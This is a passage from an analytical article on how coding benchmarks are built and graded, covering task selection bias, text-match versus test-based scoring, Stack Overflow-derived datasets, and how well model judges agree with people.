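Comparisons within Pro are more informative because the harness and the budget stay the same. Success rates were fairly stable on tasks that changed one file and fell sharply as the number of files grew. Beyond three files, the gap between frontier and smaller models widened. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 still solved more than 10% of the tasks that changed ten or more files, while open models solved almost none, though there were only 20 to 30 such tasks. A benchmark of small patches will therefore understate how much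 strong and weak models differ on large changes.

Dropping small edits also has a drawback. Programmers make many one-line repairs, so a benchmark without them overstates how hard maintenance is. Scores also did not stay low for long on large patches. The best model in the original SWE-Bench Pro results solved 43.6% of the public tasks. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, a later comparison by the Center for AI Safety that used one harness for all models, reports 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. The highest score has since passed 80%.

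### Programming languages

SWE-bench Pro's public set adds Go, JavaScript and TypeScript to Python, the only language in the original SWE-bench. Most models did better on Python and Go than on JavaScript and TypeScript, where scores ranged from almost zero to over 30% depending on the model. A Python-only benchmark can therefore overstate the coding ability of a model that is weak in other languages.

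It is harder to say how much of this comes from the languages themselves. The public set has 11 projects in four languages, or about three per language. The projects differ greatly in difficulty, so one unusually hard JavaScript project could make JavaScript as a whole look hard.

SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine languages, an average of 33 tasks per language. If a model solves about half the tasks, a 20-point difference between its scores in two languages with 33 tasks each could easily be chance. The overall score is less affected by chance than the scores for single languages, but it still depends on the mix of tasks.

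### Keeping only the tasks that models fail

A task that every model solves doesn't help rank them, so builders try to avoid such tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), for example, has no task that all seven tested models fully solve. One way to get such a set is to run current models on the candidate tasks and discard the ones they can already solve.

A well-known benchmark of this type, from the open-source programming assistant Aider, has 225 exercises from the practice site Exercism in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* explains that a model gets two attempts at each exercise and sees the test results after the first. According to LLM Stats' *Aider-Polyglot Edit*, the exercises are the ones that at most three of seven top coding models had solved, and the aim was for top models to score between 5% and 50%.

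The rule guarantees that the seven models averaged at most 3/7, or 43%, on the chosen exercises in the runs used to choose them. Later runs and other models can score higher. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 62%. In February 2025 the programmer Simon Willison reported a new top score of 64.9% in *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, and the best result that Epoch AI lists is 88%. Better models presumably account for much of that rise, but scores would rise somewhat even without them.

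Suppose a builder has 1,000 candidate tasks, runs one model once on each, and keeps the tasks the model fails.

| Model's chance of solving each task | Candidates | Failed and kept | Solved on a second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 40 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 150 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 270 | 27 |
| Total | 1,000 | 460 | 138 |

The model solved 54% of the candidates, and the benchmark keeps only the 460 it failed. On a second run, the same model solves 30% of those 460, even though it has not improved. This is regression to the mean. Many tasks entered the benchmark because the model's first attempt was unlucky, and that bad luck does not repeat on the second run.

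A second run still does not make the comparison with other models fair. A model that is equally good overall would solve 54% of the kept tasks if its weaknesses were unrelated to those of the first model, and 30% if exactly the same tasks were hard for both. Real models are likely to fall between these two cases, so the model used for selection can score up to 24 points lower than an equally good one.

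Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect on older language tasks in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four datasets with each of 18 models in turn, training simple classifiers on the model's internal representations and removing the easy examples that the classifiers could predict. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before the filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. The ranking changed with the choice of filter model, partly because the scores were so close together. Models built on the same base as the filter model did much worse than the others. The experiment did not involve code, but the bias it found does not depend on the subject.

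*Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of self-improving models, also reports a rise on a second run. The problems were chosen by how often a model solved them in eight attempts. The average solve rate was 0.522 in those attempts and 0.552 when the researchers measured it again with 128 attempts. The increase is much smaller than in the invented example, as expected, because the selection did not keep only failures and chance affects the result of eight attempts less than the result of one. The study uses the new measurement as its baseline, so the rise is not mistaken for a training gain. Benchmark builders can do the same by discarding the runs used for selection and reporting only new ones.

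Selecting tasks that models fail also concentrates faulty tasks, and new runs do not remove them. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 Verified tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved. By a deliberately strict standard, they judged 14 of the 40 (35%) invalid, while their estimate for Verified as a whole is 5% to 10%. A benchmark of only those 85 tasks would be very hard, but about a third of it might be broken. Similarly, the filtering used by Phang and colleagues kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators disagreed.

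Some builders use milder filters. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) discards a problem only if DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a moderately capable model, solves it in all ten attempts. This removed 25.1% of the Python problems. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time still has a 65% chance of staying, so a single unlucky run matters much less than in the invented example. Any remaining penalty applies mainly to DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which nobody expects to top the ranking.

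*ContextBench* (2026), which tests how well coding agents find the relevant parts of a codebase, filters more heavily. It excludes tasks that most models solve and tasks on which strong and weak models do about equally well. The second rule makes the benchmark better at ranking models, but it exaggerates how much they differ on ordinary work, which includes many tasks they handle about equally well.

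*APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark outside programming, kept the hardest groups of tasks from a pool of 599 candidates. It names the three models used to find them, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so readers can allow for a bias against those three. Without the names, readers wouldn't know which models' low scores might be due to the selection rather than to weaker ability.

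Using a model to build a benchmark does not always put that model at a disadvantage, but using its failures to decide which tasks to keep can. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), which generates tests of code security, built 40 further scenarios with a different set of models and found no systematic bias for or against the models used to build the scenarios. The two versions ranked models almost identically, with a correlation above 0.9.

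### Popular projects and ordinary software work

Jimenez and colleagues started from the most downloaded Python packages because popular projects tend to be better maintained, with clearer rules for contributors and more thorough tests. This helps in practice because building the benchmark depends heavily on tests and installation guides. Popular projects also have real users, so each task is based on a problem that somebody had.

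The same qualities make the projects unusual, since much commercial code has few tests and little documentation. Brand and Denain add that models have probably seen the popular repositories in training and know their structure and conventions, which would make the tasks easier than equally complex work in an unfamiliar codebase. Half of Verified's issues date from 2020 or earlier, and some are up to 12 years old.

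The tasks also cover a narrow range of work. Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that classes 87% of Verified's tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring. When engineers screened the tasks to remove unfair ones, they also removed vague ones, although programmers often have to work out what a vague request means. Brand and Denain still regard a very high score as strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python repositories on its own. That conclusion is reasonable, but it is much weaker than saying the model can do a software engineer's job.

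SWE-Bench Pro is closer to commercial work because it includes business applications, larger changes and some private company code, though Deng and colleagues acknowledge that it has too little Java, C++ and Rust. Employers could in principle reweight the published results to match their own mix of work. A company that mostly builds new features would give more weight to Verified's feature requests, but there are only about 45. If a model solved half of them, sampling error alone would leave its true success rate uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

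## Completion, library recommendation and code review: using what developers wrote as the answer

Programmers also use coding assistants for suggestions much smaller than a whole repair, such as the rest of a line, a library to import or a comment on a colleague's change. Benchmarks for these suggestions usually hide something a developer wrote, ask the model to supply it, and treat the hidden text as the correct answer, or ground-truth label. These tasks need no issue, no tests and often no working environment, so a script can produce thousands of them. However, the grader may accept only one of many correct answers, which raises the rejection rate *r*.

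### Choosing which line to hide

The simplest method is to delete a random line, give the model the surrounding code and compare its output with the original. *RepoCoder* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses this method in its benchmark, RepoEval, which has 200 random lines from each of eight Python projects, excluding comments, repeated lines and lines of fewer than five tokens. A second set has 200 hidden function calls from each of the same projects, all to functions defined in that project. A third set has 373 function bodies of 3 to 30 lines, from six smaller projects whose unit tests cover them.

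Random lines are often easy to predict from the code above them. Given only the current file, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo exactly reproduced 40.6% of the random lines and 34.1% of the calls. Both sets come from the same eight projects, so the 6.5-point difference comes from the choice of what to hide.

In *RepoBench*, Liu, Xu and McAuley (2023) chose lines by whether each depended on other files. A script read each file's import statements to identify names from elsewhere in the project, then found the lines that used them. The model had to predict the next line from the imports, up to 30 preceding lines and the definitions of the imported code. The table shows how often two models reproduced the line exactly in the version with shorter prompts.

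| Hidden line | Codex, Python | StarCoder, Python | Codex, Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use in the file of code from another file | 26.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Later use of such code | 39.4% | 37.3% | 45.6% |
| No code from another file | 33.5% | 33.9% | 53.1% |

In Python, a later use of imported code was easier to predict than a line with no imported code, probably because the model could copy the pattern of the earlier use. So first uses are hard mainly because nothing in the file shows how to use the imported code. Half of RepoBench's test lines in this version are first uses. If there were equal numbers of each type of line, Codex's Python average would rise from 31.3% to 33.2%.

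In *CrossCodeEval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to keep only lines that a model cannot complete from the current file. They replaced each import from the same project with an empty class and ran a program that checks code for undefined names. Any name it reported must have come from another file. They kept only the first occurrence of each name and cut the line at a random point before it, so the model had to finish the statement. They also dropped examples whose answer appeared word for word elsewhere in the project, and examples that a small model, StarCoderBase-1B, completed correctly.

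Given only the current file, GPT-3.5-turbo completed 4.9% of the Python examples exactly, compared with 40.6% of RepoEval's random lines. Some of that gap is due to the filters, which removed up to about 30% of the examples. But even if those examples had been kept and GPT-3.5-turbo had solved them all, it would have scored only 33%. The benchmarks also use different projects, so not all of the remaining gap comes from the choice of lines.

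Scores also depend on the context supplied with the task. GPT-3.5-turbo's score on CrossCodeEval rose to 10.8% when a keyword search added similar code from other files, and to 15.7% when the search query included the hidden answer. A search in real use can't include the answer, but the higher score shows how much a better search could help.

These scores are now out of date. *TDD-Agent* (2026) reports that its system, which generates code with the help of tests, solved 90.8% of a 455-problem version of RepoEval's function task. The same DeepSeek model solved 39.3% when it received only the current file, so the rest of the system accounts for more than half of the score. RepoBench is still used, although its 2023 test projects may be in the training data of newer models. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World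 Scenarios* that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from 2024, scored 29.4% on RepoBench's Python lines, and that a smaller model they trained for the task scored 35.9%.

### Scoring one completion by text and by tests

Exact match gives a completion 1 if its text is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. Edit similarity gives partial credit. It uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. For a completion *Ŷ* and an original *Y*,

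$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(\hat{Y}, Y)}{\max(|\hat{Y}|, |Y|)}$$

where the vertical bars stand for length in characters. Some benchmarks also compare the identifiers, which are the names of variables, functions and classes. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's names that are in the original with the share of the original's names that the model used. Execution-based scoring ignores the original text and runs the project's tests with the completion in place.

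Suppose a function reports whether a list called `items` is empty, and the developer wrote `return len(items) == 0`. In Python, `return not items` gives the same result for every list. The two lines differ by 10 single-character edits, and the longer one has 22 characters, so their edit similarity is 1 − 10/22, or 0.55. Writing `!=` instead of `==` would reverse the function's meaning, but it is only one edit, so it would score about 0.95.

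| Completion | Exact match | Edit similarity | Identifier F1 | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return len(items) == 0` (original) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Pass |
| `return not items` | 0 | 0.55 | 0.67 | Pass |
| `return len(items) != 0` | 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 | Fail |

Both text measures that give partial credit score the wrong answer higher than the correct one. Exact match rejects both answers, and almost all its errors are rejections of correct answers. If the developer's line was correct, an identical line is correct too, so *w*, the chance of accepting a wrong answer, is close to zero. The reported score is then roughly *a*(1 − *r*), where *a* is the share of lines the model completes correctly and *r* is the chance of rejecting a correct answer, which is unknown and may be large. A model that completes 60% of the lines correctly but writes half of those differently from the developer scores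 30%.

Training can also change *r*. Dai and colleagues rewarded their model for a small edit distance from the original line, and did not run the completed code. Its exact-match score on Python rose from 20.0% to 35.9%. Some of that gain may come from better programming, but the model could also have learned to phrase correct code the way developers do.

Formatting can lower scores even more. In the same experiments, StarCoder2-15B matched only 1.8% of RepoBench's Python lines, while the older StarCoder had matched 31.7% in the test by Liu and colleagues. The newer model is unlikely to be so much worse at writing Python. The gap more likely comes from the prompt or the way the model's answer was cut down to one line, since exact match gives no credit for a correct line with extra text attached.

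Researchers still use text measures because they don't require building an environment for every repository. *Green AI* (2026), a code completion study, gives this reason for scoring RepoBench by similarity. Benchmarks that run the code are also much smaller. RepoBench has 24,000 Python lines in its short-prompt version alone. *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation* (2026) uses RepoExec, which has 355 Python tasks, and the Python part of CoderEval, which has 230. *ExecRepoBench* (2024) has about 1,200 completions from 50 Python repositories and reports edit similarity alongside test results.

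### Whether text scores rank models correctly

A text measure could misjudge many individual answers and still rank models correctly. *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (2024), which introduced RepoExec, found a correlation of 0.92 between pass@1 and average scores on CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU adapted to code. But the scores of correct and incorrect solutions overlapped considerably, so a single CodeBLEU score is weak evidence of whether a solution works.

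Results for more recent models are less reassuring. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,800 completion tasks, with reference completions written by other models. It measured how often the code passed hidden tests, how similar its tokens were to the reference, and how relevant and helpful another AI model judged it. The table covers five of the nine models, with similarity averaged over the six programming languages.

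| Model | Passed tests | Text similarity (0–1) | AI judge (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 0.58 | 6.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 0.69 | 7.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% | 0.53 | 6.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.8% | 0.69 | 9.13 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 32.1% | 0.59 | 9.22 |

Across all nine models, the rank correlation between test results and average text similarity is 0.75, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Text similarity is therefore enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to choose between the leaders. On tasks about completing complex syntax, DeepSeek V4 Pro had higher similarity than GPT-5.5 (0.71 versus 0.67) but passed the tests less often (32.4% versus 51.4%).

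Text measures do particularly badly when the task is to edit existing code, because most of the right answer is already in the prompt. In *FixEval* (2022), a benchmark of faulty programs to repair, a baseline called Naive Copy, which returns the faulty program unchanged, scored best on measures of textual overlap. *Excision Score* (2025) compared several text measures with test results on two sets of code edits, but left exact match and edit distance out of the main comparison because they correlated poorly with the test results.

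### What programmers accept

Companies that run coding assistants can also measure what users do with the suggestions. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) defines the accept rate as accepted completions divided by completions shown. Its main measure is the ratio of completed code, which is the share of symbols in a programmer's code that come from completions. With these measures, any wording the programmer likes can count as a success, but programmers may also accept wrong code.

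Exact match tracks acceptance to some extent. *Structure-Aware Corpus Construction and User-Perception-Aligned Metrics for Large-Language-Model Code Completion* (2025) compared daily exact-match scores with the share of suggestions that users adopted and found a correlation of 0.65. The correlation was 0.75 for a measure of how much of a suggestion's beginning matches what the developer wrote, which makes sense if programmers judge a suggestion by how it starts. Because the study compared days rather than models, it does not show that either measure would rank different models correctly.

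*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ranked ten models by programmers' choices and compared that ranking with those from other evaluations. Its editor extension showed programmers two completions from different models and counted the one they accepted as the winner. The ranking used 11,604 choices by 1,642 users. Its rank correlation with each of three standard benchmarks was 0.10 or lower, and two of the three values were negative. Its correlation with the coding part of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, was 0.62. With only ten models, however, the true value behind an observed correlation of 0.10 could plausibly lie between about −0.6 and 0.7. *BigCodeArena* (2025), in which people compare models' code after running it, found a correlation of 0.43 between its ranking and that of BigCodeBench, one of the three benchmarks.

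*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports both test results and user behaviour for a new model in Microsoft's coding assistant. On a completion version of HumanEval, graded by tests, the new model solved 82.3% of the multi-line tasks and its predecessor solved 75.9%. But in a randomised experiment, the number of characters that users accepted and still had in their code after 30 seconds fell by 13.3%. The two results do not quite contradict each other, because the HumanEval comparison was with the predecessor alone, while users in the control group also had a separate completion model.

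The editor's settings also affected how users reacted, so an acceptance rate depends on the harness, just as a resolve rate does. With the settings unchanged, users dismissed 12.2% more suggestions from the new model than from the old system. After Microsoft changed how the editor requested and displayed suggestions, users dismissed 10.1% fewer than with the old system, though that reduction was only marginally significant. In another experiment with the model held fixed, dismissals fell by 22.4% when the editor stopped repeating suggestions that users had ignored.

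### Recommending a call or a library

An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions that a library or module offers to other code. To test API recommendation, a builder hides a call and asks the model which function belongs there. To test library recommendation, the builder can hide one package from a project's list of dependencies and ask the model what else the project needs. In both cases, the correct answer is whatever the developer used. If a project fetches web pages with Requests, a model that recommends HTTPX is marked wrong, even though HTTPX can do the same job.

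A model can call the right function and still fail an exact-match test, because it must also reproduce the arguments. For RepoEval's call-completion task, Zhang, Chen and colleagues searched the project for other calls to the hidden function and put them in the prompt, but GPT-3.5-turbo still matched only 55.5% of the calls exactly. Identifier matching is more lenient because it compares only the names in the code. On RepoBench's Python lines, the model trained by Dai and colleagues got every name right in 42.7% of cases and the whole line right in 35.9%. The remaining 6.8 points could be harmless differences in wording or real errors, such as a wrong operator.

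Recommenders usually produce a ranked list, so benchmarks report top-*k* accuracy, the share of tasks in which the labelled answer is among the first *k* suggestions. If the developer used Requests and the model ranks it second, after HTTPX, the model fails at top-1 and succeeds at top-2. A larger *k* therefore reduces some of the unfairness of having a single label. If two libraries are equally suitable and the model has no way to tell which one the developer chose, its expected top-1 accuracy is at most 50%, while its top-2 accuracy can reach 100%.

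The length of the candidate list matters as much as *k*. With *n* candidates, a random order puts the right one in the top *k* with probability *k*/*n*. In RepoBench's retrieval task, a system must find the piece of imported code that the next line uses. The table gives the Python results for first uses with UniXcoder, the best system Liu and colleagues tested.

| Candidates per task | Measure | Random order | UniXcoder |
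|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | Top-1 | 15.7% | 25.9% |
| 5–9 | Top-3 | 47.0% | 59.7% |
| 10 or more | Top-1 | 6.4% | 17.7% |
| 10 or more | Top-3 | 19.3% | 39.0% |
| 10 or more | Top-5 | 32.1% | 53.5% |

Choosing at random from the short candidate lists gives a better top-3 score than UniXcoder achieved on the long ones. UniXcoder's top-1 score is 8.2 points lower on the long lists, but it closed about 12% of the gap between chance and a perfect score on both, so the lower score does not mean it handled the long lists worse. A top-*k* score means little without the number of candidates, and benchmark builders should report the random baseline beside it.

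### When the right answer depends on the library release

In pandas, a Python library for data tables, programmers used to add rows with `df.append(...)`. Version 2.0 removed that method, and programmers now use `pd.concat(...)`. A completion benchmark built from a 2019 project would have `append` as the expected answer. A model that wrote `concat` would get no credit under exact match, although its code works in both old and new versions.

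VersiCode and GitChameleon, two benchmarks from 2024, make the library version part of the task. VersiCode links code to particular versions of Python libraries and hides the parts that depend on the version. In other VersiCode tasks, the model must convert code from one library version to another. GitChameleon names a library version in each problem and runs the model's code against unit tests with that version installed. GitChameleon 2.0 expanded the set of problems.

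Stating the library version in the task removes an ambiguity that could count against the model. If a task only asks for code that adds a row, an answer that uses `append` passes with pandas 1.5 and fails with pandas 2.0, so the result depends on which environment the builder chose. Running tests is also fairer than comparing text in this case, since `concat` passes in both environments. But passing the tests doesn't show that a model can distinguish between releases, because it can often use a call that works in all of them.

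### Review comments as labels

Code review has no single correct output, and tests cannot grade it directly. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) uses the comments that human reviewers wrote on 350 merged pull requests as the reference answers. Each pull request had at least two substantial human comments, and AI tools wrote no more than 30% of its comments. The model receives the proposed change and must list the problems it finds, aiming for four to six.

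A judge model, GPT-5.2, then classifies each of the tested model's comments. A comment is "confirmed" if it raises the same issue as a human comment, "plausible" if it makes a correct observation that no reviewer made, and "fabricated" if it makes a false claim or refers to code that the model was not shown. Given only the change and a short summary, the eight models found between 21% and 31% of the issues that humans had raised on a sample of 100 pull requests. The models include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and most are no longer current.

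If the model reports a real fault that every reviewer missed, its detection rate therefore does not rise. The comment does not count as a fabrication either, but it can lower the overall score, which includes a small term for efficiency (the share of the model's comments that are confirmed) and a penalty if more than 70% of the comments are merely plausible.

Suppose a change contains ten real faults of equal importance and the reviewers mentioned four. A model that reports five of the ten, chosen at random, will match two of the reviewers' four on average. All five reports are correct, but the model's detection rate is 50%. Its efficiency is 2/5, which lowers its score by 0.03 points compared with a model that reported only the two matching faults. That difference is larger than the gap between the top four models, whose overall scores lie between 0.147 and 0.153. If the reviewers had mentioned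 only two of the ten faults, the same model would match one on average. The other four of its five comments would then be "plausible", enough to trigger the penalty.

Kumar estimates that a second human reviewer would find 50% to 70% of the issues, but takes that range from earlier literature and did not test people on these pull requests. The models' low detection rates are still informative, because a fault that a reviewer bothered to point out is often worth finding. But the rates do not measure how many faults a model can find, so a model that is better than the reviewers at finding subtle faults could rank below one that notices the same things they do.

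The labels also depend on the judge. When Kumar applied the grading rules to 30 comments without seeing GPT-5.2's verdicts, the two agreed on 83% of them. On a separate set of 127 comments, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 79%. Giving credit for faults the reviewers missed would require checking the "plausible" comments by hand and adding the real faults to the answer key.

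## Tasks taken from question-and-answer sites, tutorials and notebooks

Programmers often want help with questions that never lead to a pull request, such as how to use a library, why an error appears or how part of a system works. Many post these questions on Stack Overflow, where anyone can reply, readers vote on questions and replies, and the person who asked can mark one reply as accepted. A thread contains a real problem and often an endorsed answer, but no hidden tests. A benchmark builder has to separate the question from the error messages and courtesies, find the code that answers it, and decide how to grade other answers.

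### Separating the question, its context and the answer

In *Learning to Mine Aligned Code and Natural Language Pairs from Stack Overflow*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2018) began building the CoNaLa dataset by hand. In each thread, an annotator marked the intent (what the asker wants to do), the context (preparatory code, such as imports) and the snippet (the code that does it). In a thread about removing duplicates from a list, for example, the replies also define sample lists and show printed output, neither of which is part of the solution. The annotator could reword the intent to include names from the code, because a model has no way to infer what the asker called the list.

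Of the 418 Python questions examined, only 152 asked how to do something, and the rest were set aside. In 69% of the resulting Python question-snippet pairs, the snippet was only part of a code block in the answer, compared with 46% for Java. A benchmark builder who copies whole blocks from accepted answers will therefore often include extra lines in the reference solution, and a text-match grader will mark down a model that gives only the relevant line.

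Because hand annotation is slow, the team also trained a classifier to find pairs automatically. It treats every run of consecutive lines in a code block as a candidate, so a block of *n* lines gives *n*(*n* + 1)/2 candidates, or 55 for a 10-line block. The classifier estimates the probability that each candidate answers the question in the thread's title, using clues such as whether it contains an import and how well the code matches the English. Compared with earlier rules of thumb, such as taking all the code in accepted answers, it found up to ten times as many pairs at the same accuracy, or made less than half as many errors for the same number of pairs. Mined pairs are useful for training, where a few bad examples do little harm, but a wrong pair in a benchmark causes every correct answer to be marked wrong.

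### Adding tests: DS-1000

*DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) adapts Stack Overflow questions so that answers can be graded by running code. The team collected questions about seven Python data science libraries and kept those with at least one vote, 1,000 views and an accepted answer. From a pool of 4,500, annotators chose 451 that were useful, clear, testable and, in their judgement, hard for models. More than half of the original questions were excluded because they asked for explanations or other general content, which tests cannot grade.

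The team then wrote the missing parts of each task. They added imports and sample data, named the variable that should hold the result, fixed the library versions, and corrected the reference solutions taken from popular replies. Five team members spent about 1,200 hours on this. Each problem has only 1.6 test cases on average, but the tests allow for rounding and random output where necessary. About a fifth of the problems also require or forbid particular code, for example by forbidding a slow loop where the asker wanted a fast array operation.

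To measure grading errors, Lai and colleagues reviewed 2,800 Codex answers by hand. Of the answers that passed, 1.8% were wrong, and of those that failed, 0.5% were right. If about 40% of the answers passed, which is close to Codex's score on the benchmark, the tests rejected about 0.8% of right answers (*r*) and accepted about 1.2% of wrong ones (*w*). Both rates are very low, but they reflect the mistakes of a 2022 model, and the team had already tightened the tests using sample answers from Codex. *DSCodeBench* (2025), a benchmark in the same field, criticises DS-1000 for vague, conversational task statements and for testing too narrow a range of inputs, a problem that matters more as models' mistakes become subtler.

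### Deliberately altered questions

A model trained on Stack Overflow may remember the answer to a question taken from the site. Lai and colleagues showed this with 20 exercises from numpy-100, a set whose solutions people had copied several thousand times on GitHub. They reworded the exercises, or changed them so that the old answer was wrong, for example by asking for the minimum instead of the maximum. They then altered many of the DS-1000 questions in the same way and made others harder. The table shows the share of Codex's answers that were correct.

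| Questions | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| numpy-100 | New wording, same answer | 72.5% | 50.8% |
| numpy-100 | New answer, similar difficulty | 72.5% | 23.6% |
| DS-1000 | New wording, same answer | 53.2% | 49.8% |
| DS-1000 | New answer, similar difficulty | 47.2% | 38.2% |
| DS-1000 | Harder on purpose | 46.8% | 21.0% |

In 36% of cases where the answer to a numpy-100 exercise had changed, Codex still gave the old answer. This is stronger evidence of memorisation than a lower score on an altered question, which does not prove that the model had memorised the original. The altered question may be harder, even though annotators judged the two to be of "similar difficulty".

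The final DS-1000 has 451 original questions, 387 altered ones of similar difficulty and 162 harder ones. Weighting the drops in the table by these counts suggests that the harder rewrites lowered Codex's overall score by about 4 points and the other alterations by about 2.6. Codex's score of 43.3% therefore depends partly on how many difficult rewrites the team included. It also depends on the prompt format. Codex scored 39.2% when given only the code before the gap and 43.3% when also given the code after it.

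These results are now dated. Lai and colleagues published the altered questions with their solutions in 2022, so newer models may have been trained on those too. *Knowledge-Enhanced Program Repair for Data Science Code* (2025) still relies on the altered questions to guard against memorised answers, and reports that GPT-3.5-turbo failed 562 of the 1,000 problems.

### Exercises, tutorials and notebooks

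Teaching material is easier to turn into tasks than help threads are. The writer of an exercise has to say what the code should do, and usually supplies a solution. Notebooks, which mix explanatory text with cells of runnable code, are similar. The text above a cell often describes what the cell does, and earlier cells define the variables it needs. Lai and colleagues list two earlier benchmarks built from notebooks. JuICe has 1,981 problems and compares the model's code with the reference code by exact match and BLEU. DSP has 1,119 problems, with an average of 2.1 tests for each.

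The drawback is that learners post copies of the solutions online. When the problems were changed to require different answers, Codex lost 48.9 points on numpy-100 but only 9.0 on DS-1000's Stack Overflow questions. Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the numpy-100 solutions appear online. Copying therefore raises scores on well-known exercises, possibly by a lot, but an estimate from 20 exercises and one old model is weak evidence of how much current models gain.

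### Votes, views and dates

*InfiBench* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2024) started from 23.5 million Stack Overflow questions. About 1.1 million had an accepted answer and at least three replies with positive votes, and 17,402 of those also had many views for their age. From these, experts eventually chose 234 questions in 15 programming languages and rewrote them as short instructions, the way people usually address an AI assistant.

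Such filters probably raise scores, because popular questions get copied more and questions that nobody could answer drop out. Shah, Genc and Araci (2024) add in *StackEval* that voting favours mainstream technologies and short, practical answers over niche topics. These are arguments rather than measurements, and a direct test would run the same models on filtered questions and on a random sample of the rest.

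The closest measurement concerns the popularity of projects rather than questions. In *Beyond Code Snippets*, Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) matched 1,318 Stack Overflow questions to 134 open-source Java projects. All correlations between models' scores and a project's popularity on GitHub were below 0.22 in absolute value. However, even the least popular project had 958 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), so the result provides little evidence about obscure software.

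Researchers have measured the effect of a question's age more directly. StackEval has 925 questions from January 2018 to September 2023, and its companion StackUnseen has newer ones.

| Model | StackEval | StackUnseen | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 95.5% | 83.0% | 12.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.0% | 61.3% | 26.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.5% | 47.9% | 28.6 |

Newer questions also separate the models more, with o1-preview's lead over GPT-4 Turbo growing from 7.5 points to 21.7. Memorised answers may explain part of the drop in scores, but StackUnseen also has a category that StackEval lacks, for questions about particular software versions, and models may not have learned about the latest releases. Alebachew and colleagues found a similar drop for questions posted after the models' training data ended. On a ten-point scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average fell from 6.59 to 5.44 and GPT-4o's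 from 6.97 to 5.97.

### Accepted answers as labels

An accepted answer shows that one person was satisfied at the time. Alebachew and colleagues use acceptance as a proxy for correctness without checking the answers, as many earlier studies of Stack Overflow have done. They found the questions by searching for project names, and an experienced Java developer judged 249 of the 1,318 (19%) to be unrelated to the project. They kept those questions but marked them.

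Accepted answers also go out of date. If one still recommends the `append` method that pandas has removed, a model can get credit for repeating it. Alebachew and colleagues cite earlier research showing that answers about configuration are especially likely to become obsolete, but no one has measured the effect on benchmark scores.

Sometimes several replies are valid, or the best answer combines them. InfiBench gives a rough measure of this, because Li, Geng and colleagues graded the human replies by the same criteria as the models. The accepted answers scored 52.9%, the highest-voted answers 56.3%, and the ten highest-voted replies to each question 65.2%. GPT-4 scored 70.6%, counting the best of ten attempts at each question.

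The humans' low score is partly due to the format. About 31% of the grading uses unit tests or blanks to fill in, and people who replied years earlier couldn't have followed the instructions for these. But even if accepted answers scored zero on that part, they would have earned only about three quarters of the marks on the rest. Either many accepted answers were incomplete or good answers failed the criteria. So GPT-4's higher score does not show that it gave better help than the people on the site.

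### Rubrics and model judges

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain. InfiBench's experts wrote separate criteria for each question, and a program checks them, mostly by looking for keywords. StackEval has one rubric for all questions, on a scale from 0 (wrong or irrelevant) to 3 (accurate and detailed). A language model scores each answer, and a 2 or 3 counts as acceptable, meaning the user could continue without further help.

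The table shows how well these methods agreed with people. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Benchmark | Grader | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| InfiBench | Program using experts' criteria | 85.1% |
| InfiBench | GPT-4o | 77.8% |
| StackEval | GPT-4 Turbo without the accepted answer | 78.3% |
| StackEval | GPT-4 Turbo with the accepted answer, reasoning step by step | 84.4% |
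| Alebachew and colleagues | Model judge with the accepted answer | Kappa of 0.77 and 0.87 with two engineers |

The two engineers agreed with each other at 0.78, so the judge did about as well as a second person, but the comparison covered only 30 answers. The StackEval figures come from 136 answers, so their margin of error is about 6 points either way. InfiBench's percentages count only pairs of answers where both the grader and the person had a clear preference.

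An agreement rate does not distinguish between rejecting correct answers and accepting incorrect ones. If StackEval's judge wrongly rejected 16% of correct answers and wrongly accepted 16% of incorrect ones, no model could score above 84%, yet o1-preview scored 95.5%. The judge must therefore reject very few of that model's correct answers. If most of its mistakes are accepting incorrect answers, the scores are too high.

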